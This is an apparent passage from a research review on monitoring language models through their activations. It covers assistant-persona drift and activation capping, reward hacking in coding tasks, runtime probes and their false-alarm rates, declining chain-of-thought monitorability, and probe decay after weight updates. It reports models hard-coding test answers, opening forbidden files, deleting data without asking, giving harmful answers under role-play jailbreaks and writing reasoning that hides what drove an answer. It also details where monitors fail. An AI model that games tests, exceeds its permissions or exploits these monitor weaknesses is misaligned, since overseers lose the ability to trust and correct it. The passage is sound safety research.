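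On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as accurately as the best standard autoencoder. In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens within the same event and changed between events, whereas standard features mostly grouped tokens of the same word. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part linked the words according to the correct reading, while standard features matched the misleading one. In chats, the predictable part separated the user's text from the assistant's and followed a fairly smooth path, scoring about 2 on a measure of how much the path twists, compared with 25–30 for standard features.

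The researchers also tried Park and colleagues' random-walk task. The predictable part showed the layout of the words clearly, while standard features showed it only partly. When the researchers replaced the final token's predictable part with that of another word, the predictions shifted towards that word's neighbours for four of nine words. No other set of features allowed this.

Some of this smoothness comes from the method itself, because a mixture of earlier tokens usually changes slowly. If the grid comes from mixing neighbouring words, a method that mixes earlier tokens might also be expected to reveal it. The editing experiment is better evidence that the model uses the predictable part, although it failed for more than half the words. The chat test covered only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, usually a single turn, so it doesn't show whether the method can track a reversal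 like the one in Gemma. Training was also unstable on Llama models until the researchers changed how the novel features were selected, and the method worked less well in deep layers.

In a simpler approach, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers in the company's Fellows Program averaged the residual stream across all the tokens in each user or assistant message, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. If 50 features are active at a time, an ordinary autoencoder produces 20,000 feature activations for a 400-token reply, while this one produces 50.

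The researchers trained both kinds on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95 (the correct answer is 88). The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what someone reviewing the conversation would want to know.

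Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both sets of features. When it had to identify which of ten turns a set of features came from, it was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words. But when it compared how completely the two sets described a turn, it preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

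Turn averages work well for tracking slow changes across a long conversation, because each message gives one short list of features to compare with the last. But they hide changes within a message, such as when a reply starts by refusing and ends by complying. They also rely on one fixed dictionary of features, so a feature for wrong answers could come to mean something else later in the conversation, as the factuality direction did.

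## Drift away from the assistant persona, and how to limit it

The reversed factuality direction in Gemma probably came partly from a change of role, and researchers can also measure the role itself. Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, a character developers establish in post-training. A conversation can pull them away from this character, which researchers call persona drift. Early work looked at characters assigned in a prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

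### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied drift from the default character in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They first mapped the characters each model could play:

1. They chose 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and wrote five prompts for each. The model answered 240 questions under every prompt, or 1,200 per character.
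2. A judge model filtered out answers that didn't express the character. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the remaining answers.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

In all three models, the main direction had roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The default assistant, recorded without any character prompt, was only 3% of the way from the evaluator end to the bard end. On each of the next nine directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

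Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis as a difference of means:

v = average activation as the default assistant − average activation when fully playing other characters

This direction is close to the main one (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer). The paper recommends using it instead because the main direction in another model might mean something else. A higher projection onto it means the model is closer to its default character.

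Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. When the prompt told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis seems to exist before post-training. Steering the base versions of Gemma and Llama towards the assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants, and less likely to mention a religious purpose.

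### Which conversations cause drift

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. For each combination of model and simulated user, they ran 100 conversations in each of four areas:

| Conversation | Movement along the axis |
| --- | --- |
| Coding help | Stayed in the assistant's range |
| Writing help | Mostly stayed, though Gemma drifted somewhat |
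| Therapy-like | Drifted away in all three models |
| Philosophy of AI | Drifted away in all three models |

Projections tended to be low after the user disclosed emotional distress, asked the model to reflect on its own nature or requested a particular literary voice. Practical questions and requests for edits kept the model near the assistant end.

The user's latest message alone accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer moved from the previous one. This suggests that the change is less gradual than the word "drift" implies. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker who dealt in insider information. After the user asked several ordinary questions about investing, Qwen's projection moved back towards the assistant persona, and it then refused half the time when asked about getting a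 fake passport.

Earlier turns still affect drift, partly because the latest message depends on them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) tested their influence more directly, using a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being. The experiment left the text unchanged but edited the information that attention had stored from the model's earlier replies, shifting it towards the assistant persona. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, while the edited model called itself a language model in all ten. Some of the drift therefore persists in stored activations, although this preliminary experiment used only one conversation.

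Fifteen turns may also be too few to show that coding is safe. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models drifted in agentic coding sessions lasting thousands of steps. Models can also drift towards their default behavior. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic became less hostile over long conversations, and models told to be cold became warmer. That study measured text rather than activations, so it doesn't show whether the models moved along the assistant axis.

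### Is it harmful to leave the default persona?

Lu and colleagues tested whether position on the axis predicts harmful answers. In the first turn, they put the model into one of the 275 roles and recorded its projection. In the second, they asked a harmful question. The model gave harmful answers more often when its projection was lower, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation in harmful answers.

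Distance from the assistant persona only partly explains how often a model gives harmful answers, and much of the rest depends on which character it is playing. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, so a high projection is a fairly good sign, while a low one could mean that the model is helping with a novel. Lu and colleagues claim only that leaving the assistant persona makes it possible for the model to take on harmful traits.

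*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It used a sparse autoencoder to find features that push a model away from its assistant character, and found that some features linked to storytelling had the same effect as features active during role-play. Storytelling and role-play may share part of their mechanism, which would make it hard to use a single axis to distinguish a model telling a story from one that has taken on a new identity.

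The axis is also a coarse summary of character. It took four directions to capture 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. All the directions together accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues accept that a straight line probably can't represent the whole assistant persona, and that some of it may be in the weights without appearing in the activations. They propose measuring projections onto the axis to complement behavioural tests.

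A limit set in English may not suit other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a similar assistant direction in several languages. The directions' average cosine similarity with the English one was 0.92 for high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text) but 0.71 for low-resource ones.

### Activation capping

Constantly steering a model towards the assistant end reduces harmful answers to jailbreaks, but it may also make the model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore introduced activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection falls below a set limit:

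h ← h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

Here h is the activation, v is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the limit. Suppose τ is 2. If the projection h · v is −1, then h · v − τ is −3, so the formula adds three units of v and brings the projection up to 2. If the projection is 2.5, the difference is positive, the minimum is 0, and nothing changes. Constant steering would move both:

| Projection before | After capping at 2 | After always adding 3 |
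| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once, and settled on eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the limit at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which was close to the default assistant's average. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *assistant axis*, capping leaves most behaviour untouched. But a limit near the assistant's average should also alter many ordinary answers, if only slightly.

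On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time, so after a 60% reduction, about a quarter to a third of all the prompts would still work.

Capping caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. These results may be slightly optimistic, because Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose which layers to cap and the limit. They also didn't test fiction or harmless role-play, where capping seems most likely to interfere.

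They then replayed several drifting conversations with capping on, using the same user messages. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen. Without capping, Qwen encouraged them even after they mentioned their family was worried, while the capped model hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. In another, Llama without capping eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These are individual cases with simulated users, and none of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model.

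### Capping reward hacking

Capping can be applied to other directions too. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used it on Qwen3.5-27B while the model worked on programming tasks with tools for up to 120 turns. They gave the model tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong, so it could pass them only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. The honest response was to submit a proper solution that failed the tests.

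To find a direction for hacking, they took 24 transcripts in which the model had cheated. A judge model labelled short passages of reasoning as hacking, as declining to hack, or as neither. For each of the first two groups, the researchers computed the average difference in activations from the rest of the same transcript. They scaled the two resulting directions to length 1 and subtracted one from the other:

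u = (hacking direction − declining direction), rescaled to length 1

The subtraction removes what the two kinds of passage have in common. For instance, both tend to come just before the model acts, so a direction built from hacking passages alone would partly detect that the model was about to act.

Because u points towards hacking, the cap is now an upper limit:

h ← h − max(h · u − τ, 0) u

Meek and colleagues set an upper limit on the projection at one layer while the model was reasoning. An upper limit suits this problem because brief peaks in the projection predicted hacking better than its average did.

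They also used gradient descent to train a second direction, to make the model less likely to write its earlier hacking sentences and more likely to write statements such as "I should not cheat here." They derived a third from passages where the model cited a set of written principles against reward hacking.

The table shows results from 30 tasks, each run twice. The last column shows results on the same tasks with correct tests, as a check on ability.

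| Intervention | Hacked (%) | Submitted honestly (%) | Solved correct version (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Cap on u, limit 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Cap on u, limit −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Cap on u, limit −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
| Cap on trained direction, limit −8 | 2 | 75 | 63 |
| Trained direction added constantly, strength 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Written principles in the prompt | 2 | 78 | 77 |

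Capping u nearly eliminated hacking with little apparent loss of ability. But with 60 runs per setting, the 90% confidence interval for the original solve rate is 65–83%, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate loss. Constant steering worked at least as well in this experiment. Setting a lower limit on the third direction was less effective, leaving hacking at 10% or more.

Putting the principles in the prompt worked about as well as capping. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile. They found that one added sentence, telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it passing the tests, undid most of the prompt's benefit. They didn't try the same sentence on a capped model, so it is still an assumption that capping is more robust.

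The effect carried over only partly to ordinary language tasks. On 309 prompts from a dataset called School of Reward Hacks, the unmodified model hacked 42% of the time. Capping the trained direction from the coding experiments reduced this to 34%, after the researchers had to choose new limits using 91 other examples. Capping a version retrained on the coding data to favour refusing to cheat, without any mention of submitting code, reduced it to 23%. Lowering the limit further cut hacking to 18%, but raised the share of degenerate answers from 3% to 8%, compared with 4% for the unmodified model. Constantly adding a retrained direction reduced hacking most, to 6%, but made 11% of the answers degenerate.

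### Treating the symptom

A low projection on the assistant axis may result from whatever is changing the model's behaviour rather than cause the change. If so, correcting the projection may not correct the behaviour. In the clearest example, from *ContextEcho*, steering Qwen 3 32B along the axis after a long coding session restored the projection but not the judge's score for the model's behaviour. The successful replays by Lu and colleagues show that the axis has some causal influence in shorter conversations, so the two results may reflect different kinds of drift.

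The hacking direction is similarly ambiguous. Meek and colleagues found that steering against it pushes the model towards rejecting hacks, but also towards finishing the task and submitting what it has. Some of the reduction in hacking may therefore come from the model giving up sooner. That would still help on impossible tasks, but it could hurt on difficult ones that the model would have solved with more time.

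Training may be the underlying cause of the drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that post-training leaves the assistant underspecified, so the model fills in the character from other patterns in its data. Capping can keep a model near that character but can't improve the character itself. A forum post, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, argues more broadly that personas are an incomplete model of how AI systems behave. Lu and colleagues partly agree with Nostalgebraist's criticism. They treat building a good persona and keeping the model in it as separate problems, and call for training methods that anchor the persona more firmly.

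Capping also makes the projection less useful for monitoring. The projection at a capped layer can't fall below the limit, so a normal reading there no longer shows that the model is behaving normally. Developers would have to record how much correction each answer needed and keep testing the model's behaviour directly.

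## Reading activations while a deployed model is working

Unlike activation capping, which changes what a model computes, a runtime probe only reads the activations, so developers can run it on every conversation without altering the answers. They can use it to identify which responses need checking, ideally before anyone acts on them.

### From token scores to an alert

A runtime probe makes one small calculation each time the model processes a token:

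sₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, w and b are numbers the probe learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The monitoring system combines the token scores into one score for the response or the whole session. If that score passes a threshold, the system can pause the model or send the session to a person or another language model for review.

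The calculation takes very little computing power because the model has to produce the activations anyway. For an 8-billion-parameter model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, the probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly 8 billion. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of papers, says a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of inference, while using a comparably capable language model as the monitor could double it. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, because it needs access to the activations.

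The pooling rule affects what the monitor catches. The simplest rules take the mean or the maximum of the token scores. In attention pooling, the probe also learns to give each token a relevance rₜ, and takes a weighted average:

pooled score = Σₜ aₜsₜ, where aₜ = exp(rₜ) / Σᵤ exp(rᵤ)

In these invented sessions, ordinary tokens score 0.05. The attention probe gives a relevance of 5 to the ten tokens where a brief hack happens, and 0 to all other tokens.

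| Session | Mean | Maximum | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief hack: 10 of 1,000 tokens score 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| The same hack in a session of 10,000 tokens | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Harmless: one stray token in 1,000 scores 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Sustained hack: every token scores 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the mean catches only the sustained hack. The maximum catches all three hacks but also flags the harmless session. Attention pooling classifies the shorter sessions correctly but misses the brief hack in the long session, because thousands of irrelevant tokens still receive some attention weight.

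The best rule depends on how the behaviour shows up in the activations. Meek and colleagues found that brief peaks predicted hacking, which favours a rule close to taking the maximum. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a "multi-max" attention probe, which relies on the highest-scoring tokens instead of a weighted average. The paper trained the probe on examples from outside the tasks it would monitor, and set the threshold at the score that 5% of harmless validation examples exceeded.

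### Reward hacking in three small models

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, 2026) tested runtime monitoring on Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. They fine-tuned a clean version of each model on Alpaca, which contains ordinary instructions and answers, and a hacking version on School of Reward Hacks, which contains examples that game the way a task is graded. They also made four mixed versions, in which hacks made up 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the training data.

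The monitor used activations from the last four layers. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder encoded the activation as 8,000 features, a further step compressed the result, and logistic regression gave every token a score. Wilhelm and colleagues averaged the scores over all tokens and then over the four layers, and counted a final average of at least 0.5 as a hack. This monitor requires more computation than a plain probe because of the autoencoders. For Llama, computing the features takes about 130 million multiplications per token, or 1.6% of what the model itself needs.

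The researchers trained the monitor only on the clean and fully hacking versions, so the mixed versions tested whether it would work on models it had not seen. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was really a hack. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alerts that are right with the share of hacks caught, for answers written without any reasoning first:

| Hacks in training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
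| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor transferred fairly well to the mixed versions. Its average score also rose with the share of hacks in the training data, although in Qwen the rise levelled off.

The F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers in each set were hacks. A monitor that flags every answer scores 0.95 if 90% of the answers are hacks. Qwen's lowest score, 0.784, is for the fully hacking version that the monitor had trained on. Flagging every answer would produce the same score if GPT-4o labeled about 64% of them as hacks.

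The training labels recorded which version of the model was running, not whether a particular answer was a hack, so every token from the hacking version counted as an example of hacking. The monitor may therefore have learned to recognise the effects of fine-tuning on School of Reward Hacks, including the dataset's style and typical topics. Testing both versions on identical prompts removes differences in the questions but not in how the models learned to write. A better control would be a version fine-tuned on honest answers to the same tasks.

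The results also can't show that activations reveal more than text. The labels treated as correct came from GPT-4o, which read only the text, so any hack that the monitor found and GPT-4o missed would count as a false alarm.

For the same reasons, a high score isn't evidence that a model "knows" it is cheating. Supporting that claim would require a probe fitted to something closer to knowledge, such as the model's judgments of whether other programs cheat. The claim would be easier to defend if that probe also responded when the model itself cheated, and if steering along the probe's direction changed whether the model admitted to cheating.

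### How the signal develops during reasoning

Wilhelm and colleagues then asked the models to reason before answering, for about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens, and averaged the monitor's scores over blocks of 64 tokens. The pattern depended on the model:

- In Llama, the score was high early in the reasoning and gradually fell.
- In Qwen, it rose towards the end.
- In Falcon, it rose late if 5% or 10% of the training data were hacks, and was more even with higher shares.

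These patterns were similar at all four lengths. The paper concludes that warning signs often appear early, which fits Llama much better than Qwen. A monitor that checked only the first block would work best on Llama and could miss hacks in Qwen. Averaging over the whole reasoning would dilute Qwen's late rise, so developers need to choose the pooling rule and threshold separately for each model. Even 512 tokens is short compared with the reasoning of current frontier models, so it is unclear whether the patterns hold for them.

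Reasoning also raised the average score in some models, most clearly in the Llama and Falcon versions trained on 5% or 10% hacks. Qwen's score changed little or fell. The clean versions' scores stayed low, and the versions trained on mostly hacks already scored too high to rise much. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can amplify hacking that is already present, though they call the evidence correlational. Part of the difference could come from the measurement, because the monitor read the reasoning in one case and the answer in the other.

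### Why most alerts are false

False alarms are an even bigger problem for runtime probes than for forecasts of fine-tuning, because serious misbehaviour is much rarer in deployed models. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is bad, and a probe catches 90% of bad sessions while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. A million sessions would include 100 bad ones, of which the probe catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. The share of alerts that are right is

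90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Lowering the false alarm rate helps a great deal. This table assumes that the probe still catches 90% of bad sessions, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold usually misses more of them:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million sessions | Alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

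A rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for serious misbehaviour by current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 overstepped restrictions to finish the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra redid the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, using simulated tools. A text-based monitor flagged 34 of the results, about 1 in 1,600, for severe misbehaviour such as deleting cloud data without asking. At that rate, about 5% of the same probe's alerts would be correct. The true rate of misbehaviour could be higher or lower, because the monitor may have missed some cases or flagged harmless ones.

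The threshold in the reinforcement learning study, with its 5% false-alarm rate, suits training on a task with a loophole, where hacks can be common. If half of all attempts were hacks and the probe caught 90% of them, about 95% of its alerts would be right. If only 1 session in 10,000 were bad in deployment, fewer than 1 in 500 of its alerts would be right.

False alarms are more likely in long sessions if the system raises an alert whenever any single response looks bad. If errors are independent and the false alarm rate is 1% per response, a harmless session of 50 responses has a 39% chance of at least one alert. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on whole sessions of realistic length.

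Very low false-alarm rates are also difficult to verify. If a probe raises no false alarms on 10,000 harmless sessions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, fewer than a quarter of the alerts in the example above would be correct. Estimating how many bad sessions the probe catches is even harder, because real examples are scarce and developers have to rely largely on artificial ones.

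For these reasons, a probe works better as a first filter than as a final judgment. Suppose a language model reviews every session the probe flags, and it too catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| Sessions | Bad | Harmless | Share that are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Also flagged by the reviewer | 81 | 100 | 45% |

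The reviewer reads only 1% of sessions, and people have to investigate 181 out of a million. But the two stages together miss 19 bad sessions instead of 10. The calculation assumes that the probe and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. If legitimate security work looks suspicious to both, people will have to investigate many more harmless sessions.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that combining probes with classifiers greatly reduced inference costs and lowered error rates. That work was about detecting misuse by people, such as jailbreaks. Developers can collect many more examples of such misuse than of a model misbehaving by itself. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

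### Written reasoning reveals less

Developers have usually monitored models by having another model read their actions and chain of thought. Reading activations has become more important because the chain of thought is getting less informative.

*Monitoring Monitorability* introduced the tests that OpenAI now uses to measure this. In one kind, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and a monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. In another, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took to solve a problem. In a third, the monitor has to predict some property of the output, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests. The monitor sees the model's reasoning, its actions and outputs, or both.

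A monitor's score depends on the share of positive cases it identifies and the share of negative cases it clears. If the score is the product of these shares, a monitor that identifies 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. In the original study, reading the chain of thought worked better than reading actions alone, and longer chains were usually easier to monitor.

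GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths when the monitor read only the reasoning. The gap narrowed for longer chains. OpenAI attributes most of it to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Sometimes Astra writes almost no reasoning. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra also generally scored lower than Sol when the monitor saw everything, but it scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and outputs.

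OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning, such as writing it all in lowercase. Low controllability is reassuring because it suggests that the reasoning is hard to shape and so more trustworthy as evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low controllability across frontier reasoning models. The September measurements, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, were very different:

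| Model | Instructions followed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In December, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests.

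OpenAI found that Astra could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning than earlier models could. It says AISI's tests suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity in the base model. (A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.) *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a 2026 forum post by draganover, compiles more evidence of the link with perplexity. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

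If these links hold, ordinary progress in pretraining will make written reasoning less useful to monitors. OpenAI expects this but acknowledges that controllability and how well models perform without written reasoning are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

A model that is harder to monitor doesn't necessarily behave worse. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 34 severe flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But some of that difference could come from cases the monitor missed, since monitors detect less in Astra even when they have access to everything it writes.

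OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. Activations can be monitored even when a model doesn't write down its reasoning, and the F1 scores that Wilhelm and colleagues reported came from answers without written reasoning. However, GPT-4o could recognise those hacks from the answer alone. Detection is harder when a model's answer and reasoning both look innocent, and developers then need independent evidence of what the model did to test a probe. A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect, whereas natural language autoencoders describe activations in words. What a probe measures may change during a long conversation, as happened with the factuality direction in Gemma, and an update to the model's weights may make the probe unreliable.

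## Whether probes stay valid when the model's weights change

After an update to a model's weights, a probe fitted to the old version may score the new activations wrongly.

Suppose a probe's scores average 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Now let an update turn the direction that separates the two groups by an angle θ and change nothing else. The old probe captures only the part of the separation that still lies along its own direction, which is 4 cos θ. The chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one becomes

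AUROC = Φ(4 cos θ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below assumes that harmless requests still average 0 and that the developer keeps the alert threshold at 2.

| Turn | Separation left | Random pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 4 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 30° | 3.5 | 99.3% | 93% |
| 60° | 2 | 92% | 50% |
| 90° | 0 | 50% | 2% |

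The threshold fails long before the ranking does. After a 60-degree turn, the probe misses half of the harmful requests because their average score has fallen to the threshold of 2. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch 84% of them but raise the false alarm rate from 2% to 16%.

### Probes carried across ordinary updates

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training prompts included safe requests with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat version and a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts was rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed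 by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

The formula above predicts small losses for turns of this size, and the actual losses were even smaller. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88–98% of the available separation, compared with the 82–86% predicted from the angles. Part of the turn may have been perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Tsatsos concludes that the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works and that developers should measure the probe's accuracy directly.

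The thresholds transferred less well. The same probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful on the base models, and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much larger losses from some updates. The study fitted probes for four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, to chat models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. It then tested them after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, did little damage, but fine-tuning with small adapters often did a lot:

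| Update | Probes whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Probes left below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA adapter on a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had a drop this large, compared with 8% of the probes that separated requests a model should refuse from those it should answer.

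The two studies may disagree partly because they probed different tokens. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the user's text, while Duan used the final token of the formatted prompt, just before the model answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) swapped probes between base and post-trained versions of six open models. The swapped probes lost little accuracy on the tokens of the input text but transferred only partly at the token where the model gives its answer. In a smaller check, Duan also found that probes on the model's responses lost more performance than probes on prompts (0.08 against 0.03). This is a drawback for alignment, where developers mostly want to monitor what the model is doing.

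After an update, the model's activations usually still contain the information the probe was trained to detect. In 42 cases, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model's activations, and it typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also restored the old probes' performance without any labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and giving the mapped activations to the old probe. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, by the lenient standard of recovering at least half the loss. The personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original AUROC. However, the map might hide a real change in what the model represents, because it treats every difference as a change of coordinates.

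A probe can also remain accurate while its relation to behaviour changes. In every model Laubrock tested, probes could distinguish true negated statements from false ones, but several base models' answers didn't reflect this distinction until post-training corrected them. Post-training can also make a model represent related concepts less similarly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes transfer between ordinary falsehoods and sycophantic lies much better in base models than in chat models. A probe for factual lies might therefore miss more sycophantic lies after post-training.

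### Training on the probe's score

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's representation of a concept as a side effect, but if the probe's score is part of the training objective, training acts directly on whatever the probe measures. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies how this affects both the model's behaviour and the probe.

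They distinguish between expressing a concept and relying on it. Expression is how much of the concept appears in a model's outputs or activations. Reliance is how much the concept influences a decision. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, but its score shouldn't depend on it. A chat model has to rely on recognising harmful requests in order to refuse them, but it shouldn't express harmful content in its answers. Either rule can become a penalty:

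training loss = task loss + λ × violation

The violation for expression grows with the probe's score on the model's response. The violation for reliance can be the square of the rate at which the model's output changes as the activation moves along the concept's direction. For example, if moving the activation by 0.1 along the gender direction raises a résumé's score by 0.05, the rate is 0.5 and the violation is 0.25, regardless of how clearly the activation encodes gender.

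An expression penalty can make high-scoring responses less likely, like an ordinary negative reward. If the researchers also let gradients pass through the probe score, training can adjust the weights so that the same response gets a lower score, which can reduce the penalty without improving the behaviour.

Fel and colleagues tested both versions on Qwen3.5-9B with a number puzzle in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised cheating from about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates. Both versions of the penalty nearly eliminated cheating, and the model came to solve 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. In a second experiment, they trained two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to stop giving harmful answers. The original probes fared very differently depending on the gradients:

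| Experiment | Original probe before training | Original probe, gradients passed through | Original probe, no gradients through score | New linear probe, gradients passed through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

In one model, the harmfulness direction turned by about 50°, but the original probe still scored 0.84. This is more evidence that the angle is a poor predictor of whether a probe still works.

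To describe such results precisely, Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring. Each level allows more of the original monitor to change:

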